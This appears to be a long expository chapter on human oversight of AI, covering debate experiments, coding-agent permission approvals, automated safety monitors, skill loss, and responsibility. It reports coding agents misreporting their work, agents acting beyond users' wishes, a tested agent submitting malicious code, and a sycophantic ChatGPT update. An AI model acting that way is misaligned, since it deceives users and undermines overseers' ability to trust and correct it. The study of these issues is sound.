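Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. The researchers hoped that each system would expose the other's errors, and that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which they assign to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

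Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of help. Guessing would score 50%.

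| Experiment | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges abandoned a correct first answer about half the time when a single adviser argued against it. Debate protected judges with mainstream views much better, and their final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher than with an adviser. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

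The comparison between debate and an adviser is less clear in the newer experiment. Judges who saw a debate improved significantly, but they started ten points lower than judges with an adviser. The two groups' final scores differed by nine points, a gap that could easily arise by chance with about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other.

Voting gave the best results, and discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve their accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A hospital could use both findings by having several people vote and sending cases to a specialist when the voters are unsure.

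Judges still did much worse than AI working alone. Carro and colleagues put the same kinds of questions to five commercial models less capable than the debaters, and these models answered 85% to 93% correctly before seeing any debate. A user with good reason to trust such a model would do better to ask it than to judge a debate. Debate is meant for cases where she has no good reason to trust the model, for example because it may be trying to deceive her.

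Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI does not reliably help either. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this fall was not quite statistically significant.

### Who checks the helper?

Critics, debaters and wardens are opaque neural networks too. A sceptic can object that if a second opaque system checks the first, the second also needs checking, and so would a third system added to check the second. Recchia and colleagues call a similar difficulty a "dependency trap". People want help from AI where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there.

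The usual reply is that checking a specific claim can be easier than producing it. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a program that should open files only in one permitted folder, and CriticGPT generated a warning that a folder with a similar name could get past the check. A programmer can create such a folder and see whether the program opens files in it. She does not need to trust CriticGPT, because a false warning would waste only a few minutes. Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case, since a small program can do all the checking.

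The fact-checking experiment supports this reply when the AI gives people evidence, but not when it gives them a verdict. People could read a quotation and decide whether it supported the sentence, so quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong. A verdict with reasons misled them because it gave them more to believe without making it easier to check. The freelancers' results also limit the reply, because after 20 minutes of research per question they were no more accurate than the model they were checking.

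The reply also covers only the errors that the helper points out. Suppose a haemorrhage model misses 10 of 100 bleeds, and a hospital adds a second model that finds 80 of the 100. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the second will find about eight of the ten missed bleeds, and the physician can check each spot it highlights. But if it misses every bleed that the first model misses, she will see no sign that anything is wrong.

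The confident error about Mission Aviation Fellowship is a real example of such a shared blind spot, because the helper was the classifier's own confidence. A count of informative words, which anyone can understand, did much better. So a helper can be useful because it fails in different ways from the system, and it doesn't need to be a neural network.

Debates between two copies of one model may have the same weakness, since neither copy will challenge a false belief that both hold. Carro and colleagues found a related problem when panels of AI judges discussed a debate. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched answers 25.8% of the time when they were right, but only 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. In panels that mixed models, they switched 18.7% of the time when right and 25.8% when wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had instructed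 the judges to hold true or false beliefs, and some may have followed that instruction more firmly than others.

A hospital can stop the regress by testing the model and its helper together. Specialists can examine a random sample of the scans on which neither reported a bleed. The earlier sample-size formula then gives an upper limit on how often the pair misses a bleed, under the same conditions as for a single model. The hospital can apply the formula without understanding the helper.

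## How users oversee deployed systems

People in experiments usually know they are supposed to judge a system's answers. At work, people check a system while trying to finish something else, and they mostly decide for themselves how much to read. The best evidence of how people do this comes from programmers who use software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by editing files and running commands. Programmers can read and test the code an agent writes, so they are better placed to check its work than most end users.

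### What developers read and what they skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, listing actions it must never take, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the job into small pieces. Hardly any watched the agent work. They checked the result afterwards, with a level of care that depended on the job. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, approved every line because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

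When reading everything took too long, the developers used shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some accepted code that passed its tests, although tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Many skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement does not help if both make the same mistake.

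Developers also tended to trust the agent where they knew least. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Reading all of an output is a weak check if the reader can't reliably tell whether it is correct.

The developers found agents' code slower to review than their own because they had not worked through it by writing it themselves. After asking for one fix, they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the developers' review shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, so people who delegate longer ones may have to skip more of the review.

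### Approving, interrupting and automating

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

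A high approval rate alone is poor evidence of fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. Let d be the share of requests that a careful user should refuse, c the share of those that users do refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that they refuse anyway, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. The approval rate is

1 − dc − (1 − d)f.

When dangerous requests are rare, the share of requests that users approve is almost useless for estimating how many dangerous ones they catch. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of harmless ones. They approve 97.0% of all requests if they miss every dangerous one and 96.9% if they catch them all. A high approval rate would show that users miss many bad requests only if bad requests were common. If 10% of requests deserved refusal, users who refused only 3% of all requests would approve at least 70%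 of the bad ones.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they are willing to turn plans down. But they can have good reason to reject a plan that isn't dangerous, such as preferring a different approach.

Measuring c requires planting requests that users should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on a real project might be more careful.

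The approval rate also leaves out actions the agent took without asking permission. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Users automate more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one user message), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users shift with experience from approving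 each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. An agent that no longer pauses for permission works longer without stopping, so users have more time to interrupt it. Users who dislike the agent may also give up before their 750th session. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified by reason, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

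In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans from asking users for permission to having a second AI model block risky actions. This model blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so having a person check the commands it allowed would have added very little. An earlier version did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic cautioned that the model was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

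Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the new mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

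### What people say they check

Surveys can describe habits that logs do not record. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums. All 115 answered the question about reviewing changes, and 107 answered the remaining questions. Respondents could choose more than one statement.

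| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% |
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Letting the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Skimming permission requests | 33.6% |
| Having become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Approving requests by default | 20.6% |

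The survey sample is not representative. People who care about permissions were probably more likely to answer, so Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share of users who have become less careful is even higher than a third. People may also overrate their understanding. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but in the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work, and tested and released the code without reading any of it.

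In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. About 59% of the code that agents wrote remained in the versions that users saved to their projects. These users, who are early adopters, therefore corrected agents often, but mostly after the agent had finished.

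Users correct only what they notice. When agents had written more than 99% of the code, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of that code, compared with 0.12 in code written by people. The projects may have differed in other ways, and scanners raise false alarms. Still, a security weakness is easy to overlook because the program usually works until somebody attacks it.

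Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for misunderstandings between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of the same collection. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 23% of them, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by announcing success too early. Only 9% of the episodes ended with a visible fix, and in 91% of those the user had to correct the agent explicitly.

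Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the user had objected to something, so faults that nobody noticed are missing from their data. They also could not see when users silently rejected the work or repaired it themselves. The 91% figure is therefore not the share of all faults that users catch. To estimate how many faults users miss, someone would have to examine a random sample of the work they accepted.

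Even a user's honest report of having checked a system may be weak evidence that the check was adequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study, participants made only generic checks in 23 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, such as rerunning a supplied example that did not expose it. Self-reports can also understate attention. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 developers as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. Twenty said the label did not change how they reviewed, but developers looked longer at the labelled code.

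### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator must still take over in the rare cases that the machine cannot handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

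1. Nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions in advance, so someone has to judge them while it works.
2. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can assess them, and keeps asking for approval.
3. The person tires and falls back on quick impressions.
4. Because the agent now does the underlying work, the person also loses the skill needed to judge it, or never acquires it.
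5. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, the agent learns to produce what tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and the evidence for these steps varies. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which supports the third step. The fifth step is a risk, not something observed, though the earlier experiments on models trained for human approval show how it could happen.

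The most direct field evidence for the central claim, that users lose skill, comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The physicians found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

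Physicians need this skill when the AI leaves a growth unmarked. But the study did not randomly assign physicians to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The study also does not show that patients fared worse overall, since AI can find growths physicians would have missed. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if physicians get better results with the AI, so long as the AI keeps working.

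Some of airline pilots' skills seem to fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the usual displays, and those who reported letting their thoughts wander while the automation flew tended to do worse. Users may therefore keep more of their skills if they watch a system attentively than if they are merely present.

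Mitchell and colleagues also cite less direct evidence, a study that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The study did not measure whether those people could catch a system's errors. Research on students is more relevant. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nishant Balepur and colleagues, in which students who used coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less well. A radiologist who has trained with AI from the beginning may likewise never have learned to work without it.

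Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for users to judge, while an agent takes actions that users have to authorise as they happen. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. The records that Tang and colleagues studied give this argument some support. Misunderstandings became less common over time, but a growing share of them involved agents misreporting their work. Users then get less practice at spotting faults, and a larger share of the remaining faults come with a false report that all is well.

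Besides cognitive forcing, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people take turns reviewing and regularly do the work without AI. A deployer such as a hospital could also plant known errors and see who catches them. Approval rates don't measure this, but staff may resent the monitoring. It is unknown whether these measures preserve skill over years.

### Faults that many users find together

Users can also pool what they notice. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Hong Shen and colleagues described how ordinary people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in the systems they use. They argued that users can find problems that expert audits miss, even without knowing how the system works, because they use it in situations that no auditor thought to test.

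In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of photographs seemed to favour white faces. Others tested this by posting tall pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapping the positions to see which face the preview kept. Twitter replied that its tests before release had found no racial or gender bias. When its researchers tested the program again on many pairs of photographs, they found that it did favour white people, by 4 percentage points relative to equal treatment, and women, by 8.

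Users have since detected sudden changes in language models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in automatic evaluations and a small user trial, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after users compared their experiences and complained widely. The company later said that the update had made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged the flattery because users had rewarded it when rating individual answers.

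That August and September, users complained that Anthropic's Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three faults in its computing infrastructure and admitted that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. One fault, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. A single user could hardly have told this apart from Claude's ordinary mistakes. Even with many reports, Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes, partly because different users were describing different faults.

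Pooling reports from many users can reveal faults that a single user would rarely encounter. Suppose a haemorrhage model has a fault that affects one scan in 20,000. A physician who reads ten scans a week would encounter it about once in 38 years. A thousand physicians reading at that rate would read 520,000 scans a year, and the fault would affect about 26 of them. If they notice half of these errors and report a tenth of the ones they notice, the vendor receives one or two reports a year. Having many users helps only if they notice and report errors and someone combines the reports.

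The thousand physicians' scans come from the cases the model handles in actual use, so a fault that often matters in practice will probably turn up among them. The scans also have to be varied, because a thousand physicians in similar hospitals would learn little about how the model handles children or an unfamiliar scanner.

People who don't use a system can also help oversee it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that an agent it was testing had submitted malicious code to a public software project, whose maintainer rejected it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* credits a student with warning the maintainer.

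Nobody can calculate a system's failure probability from public reports, because nobody knows how many outputs people looked at without complaining. The reports can also be mistaken. In 2019, a software developer complained publicly that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and others told similar stories. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. The couples had noticed a real difference but lacked access to the other applications they would have needed to explain it.

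Users also miss real faults because of the same limitation. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job cannot notice that an algorithm showed it mainly to men. Pooling users' reports also fails to reveal errors that look right to everyone who sees them. If a model fails to detect a faint bleed and the physician agrees that the scan is normal, nobody files a report unless the patient returns and someone looks at the first scan again.

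## What responsibility requires a user to know and control

If the haemorrhage model and the physician both miss a bleed, the patient's family will want to know who is responsible. Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for responsibility: the person must have known, or been able to know, the relevant facts about what she was doing, and she must have had enough control to act differently. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial does not meet the first condition, and one who knows which drug the patient needs but has none in stock does not meet the second.

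Opacity and unbounded inputs mainly threaten the physician's knowledge. She can reject any output, but she cannot foresee which scans the model will misread. A lack of time or an employer who expects her to follow the model can threaten her control. The two conditions are connected, however, because she can make little use of her power to reject outputs if she cannot tell when to reject them.

People disagree about how much a user must know to be responsible. Through testing, she can learn how often a model errs and for which patients, but not whether it has misread a particular scan. That is enough if responsibility requires only knowing the model's error rates, but if it requires knowing whether each reading is correct, she often cannot meet it.

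### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, took the stricter view. For ordinary machines, he explained, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement:

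1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which nobody can read directly or test in full.
3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything it does.
4. So it can do harm for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

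One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. When the system wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, Matthias finds nobody to blame, since the designers made a sensible choice and the system's limits were known. An expert could confirm each diagnosis, but a clinic with an expert would not need the system.

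The physician's case is different because she is an expert and is present when the model is used. Her hospital can also insist on a model that stays fixed after testing, whereas several of Matthias's examples, such as a lift controller that adapts to the traffic in its building, keep learning in use. These differences weaken the argument but don't defeat it, because even a fixed network is unreadable.

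The first premise is the most doubtful. A drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit, and may be unable to control the car by then, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, also discuss a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot blame the coin for the result, even though she could not predict it. Similarly, a hospital may be responsible for choosing to rely on a model. Its responsibility depends on what it knew or should have found out beforehand, for example whether it had tested the model on patients who had had brain surgery.

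Matthias accepts part of this reply, allowing that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings. But he denies that statistics can settle the matter, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. He is right about that, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee, since surgeons take responsibility for operations they know will sometimes go wrong.

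In a harder case, the hospital tested the model properly and the physician searched the scan carefully, but they still missed a faint bleed. Perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias himself says that when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, society blames no one and shares the cost. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses the term "deflationists" for people who think that existing institutions can deal with learning machines too, so there is no special gap. It calls those who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists", and counts Matthias among them.

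Part of this disagreement is about blame. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that an organisation may be accountable without having directly caused the harm, because it can pay for the damage or explain what happened. A hospital can owe the family an explanation and compensation even if none of its staff did anything wrong. A family that wants somebody to blame may still feel that something is missing, but that is also true of many accidents that don't involve AI.

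The reply about choosing to rely on a system shifts responsibility towards whoever made the choice, and a physician may have had no say in it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system involving a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who did. Their feelings followed the two traditional conditions for responsibility, but this does not establish how responsible they were.

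### Blame for the person nearest the accident

In practice, people often blame the human operator even when she had little knowledge or control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computer also switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings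 as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

The official investigation listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback they received from the aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that the certification rules also made the crew more likely to be blamed. Under those rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if a crash follows, only the pilot can have failed.

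Elish says the pilots had enough information to react, and she does not claim they were blameless, but she says the system had left them badly placed to use that information. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft.

In May 2026, a French appeals court found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Both companies plan to appeal, and Airbus (2026) points out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

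Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and Elish notes that the press blamed the computer. The physician is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because once the patient is known to have had a bleed, someone can point to it on the scan and ask why she did not see it.

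### Meaningful human control

A hospital could try to prevent such misplaced blame by ensuring that people really control the system. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition that also applies to civilian systems. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. They extended that process to include machines, which gave them two conditions for meaningful human control.

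The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. The physician's reasons include finding every dangerous bleed and sparing healthy patients needless treatment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. It gave right answers without tracking the right property. A haemorrhage model that responds to the make of scanner would fail in the same way, even if its record so far were perfect.

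Tracking concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, so no one can fully confirm it when inputs are unlimited. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore accept a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the purpose. They also suggest simplifying the system's surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Similarly, a hospital could avoid using the model on patients who have had brain surgery until it has tested the model on enough of their scans.

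The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. This condition commonly fails because no one person meets both requirements. For example, a vendor's engineers may know that their model performs poorly on surgical patients but consider diagnosis the physician's job, while the physician accepts that job but believes that the model works equally well for everyone.

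Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a user understand a system's capabilities and possible effects. If they required an account of how the weights produce each output, nobody could provide it, and no large neural network could be under meaningful human control. For the physician, the required understanding could mean knowing how often the model misses bleeds and in which patients, what she can and cannot conclude when it highlights nothing, and how to report a suspected decline in its performance. Tests can supply most of this knowledge without anyone examining the network's internal workings.

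She can also understand the model's possible effects because it has few kinds of output, however many inputs it can take. It can miss a bleed or raise a false alarm, and she knows the consequences of each. A coding agent has many more kinds of output, so its user may find the tracing condition harder to meet even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the haemorrhage model.

Someone other than the physician, such as a designer or a hospital safety officer, could meet the condition, so a system may count as under meaningful human control while the physician controls very little. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give users a duty to check in advance, or have someone check for them, that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers, in turn, have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. A vendor that prevented hospitals from testing its model on their own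 scans would violate this duty.

### What a person can change

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how a person's influence should enter the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this influence by treating the machine as an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, put a question to an oracle and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is the person, who may answer rightly or wrongly. This use of "oracle" is unrelated to the term "test oracle".

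They call a question a real query if different answers can lead to different sets of possible final outputs. The person may stop the program at any question, but stopping does not count as an output. This gives three kinds of set-up, which they illustrate with a program that plans a driver's route.

| Set-up | Real queries | What the person can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Whether the program finishes | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
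| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The final choice | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | Two or more, perhaps without limit | Intermediate steps and the result | The driver and the program settle the timing, stops and route together |

In the first set-up, the hospital's software would file the model's reading automatically unless the physician blocked it. In the second, it would show her the probability and the highlights and record whichever diagnosis she chose. In the third, it might prompt her to enter whether the patient had had brain surgery, and analyse the scan again after she dismissed a highlight.

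Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the program is doing and the questions divide one large black box into several smaller ones. But the number of questions can overstate the user's control. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions gives a person no more power in theory than one choice from a list of all 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, although nobody could read such a list. A program might also ask questions and ignore the answers. If the program has no randomness and asks nothing further, the physician can test for this by changing her last answer and seeing whether the output changes. A change shows that the program used her answer, but the same output doesn't prove that it ignored her, because some other answer might have made a difference.

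Their main example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but repeatedly misclassified her, and it warned the human operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down since six seconds before impact, allegedly at her phone. She, rather than Uber, faced criminal liability, even though Uber had a poor safety culture and had expected her to stay alert through long periods with nothing to do.

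Whether this was trivial monitoring is debatable. The operator could not influence the software's decisions, but she could take the wheel. Whether that counts as changing the output or stopping the program depends on whether "the system" means the software or the whole car. The physician's case has the same ambiguity, since she can block the model's reading and write her own report. The classification is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for deciding how much a particular person could have done.

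Chiodo and colleagues also argue that involved interaction unavoidably makes it harder to tell whether the person's or the program's contribution caused an error, and that the difficulty grows the more often the two take turns. Logs reduce this problem, because an investigator can rerun the program with one answer changed. But the change may lead to new questions, and the investigator can only guess how the physician would have answered them.

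### Control over everything around the network

Scientists face a similar problem when they use neural networks in research. The late philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that computational methods are pushing people away from the centre of science. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs his case roughly as follows:

1. A neural network forms its own representations of what it studies, and people do not design them.
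2. These representations are spread across many neurons and may correspond to no human concept.
3. So scientists cannot translate them into the terms of their own field.
4. So scientists cannot tell whether the network's results meet the field's standards, or follow how it reached them.

Ratti uses the term "epistemic control" for what they lose, and defines it by adapting the tracking and tracing conditions to scientific standards. One of his two replies to Humphreys is that opacity prevents scientists from reaching some of their goals but not others. A biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops needs to know how the parts of a model correspond to genes and processes in the cell, and she can't learn this from a large network. But if she only wants to sort tumours into types, she can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements.

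His other reply is that the network is only one part of a process in which people choose the problem, the data and the measure of success. For example, developers often score a classifier by combining its precision P, the share of its alarms that are real, with its recall R, the share of real cases that it finds:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

β expresses how much more recall matters than precision. Suppose one haemorrhage model finds 95% of bleeds but half its alarms are false, while another finds 80% of bleeds and 90% of its alarms are real. With β = 1, the second model scores higher, 0.85 to 0.66. With β = 3, which makes missed bleeds count for much more, the first scores higher, 0.87 to 0.81. Somebody has to decide how bad a missed bleed is, and they can do that without knowing the model's weights.

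These choices give people control, but only over what they think to specify. A developer can choose the data and the measure carefully and still produce a model that responds to the scanner. Ratti himself uses such shortcuts to illustrate a loss of control. He also concedes that the tools can influence their users' aims, since biologists may come to favour prediction over explanation simply because the tools are good at prediction.

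The larger difficulty for an end user is that other people make most of these choices. The physician did not select the training scans or β. Unless the hospital asks about them, the vendor decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed bleed.

### Relying on what we cannot inspect

Physicians prescribe drugs whose workings they do not fully understand, board aircraft they have not inspected and accept the opinions of colleagues whose brains they cannot examine. If this is responsible, relying on an opaque model might be too, depending on what makes these familiar kinds of reliance reasonable.

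Medicines are the best precedent for relying on a track record alone. Aspirin was on sale for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Trials also can't include every possible patient, so medicine has to generalise from samples to an unlimited variety of people. The same kind of evidence can support a haemorrhage model if the hospital's patients resemble those in the tests. But a drug's track record is for one fixed substance, whereas a vendor can replace a model overnight. Also, differences between patients that are too small to notice rarely change a drug's effect much, but imperceptible noise in an input can reverse a network's answer.

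Passengers rely on a track record too, but they also rely on institutions. Engineers, inspectors and mechanics support the pilot, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, and some of them understand the parts of the plane that he does not. Much of this applies to AI. A hospital can demand independent tests and incident reports, and withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. Investigators can also run the same scan through the same model again, which they cannot do with a pilot's decision. But they cannot find an engineer who can explain why the network missed a bleed in the way that an engineer can explain why a sensor froze. Institutions for AI therefore have to depend more on testing, and testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates required of the most critical systems in aviation.

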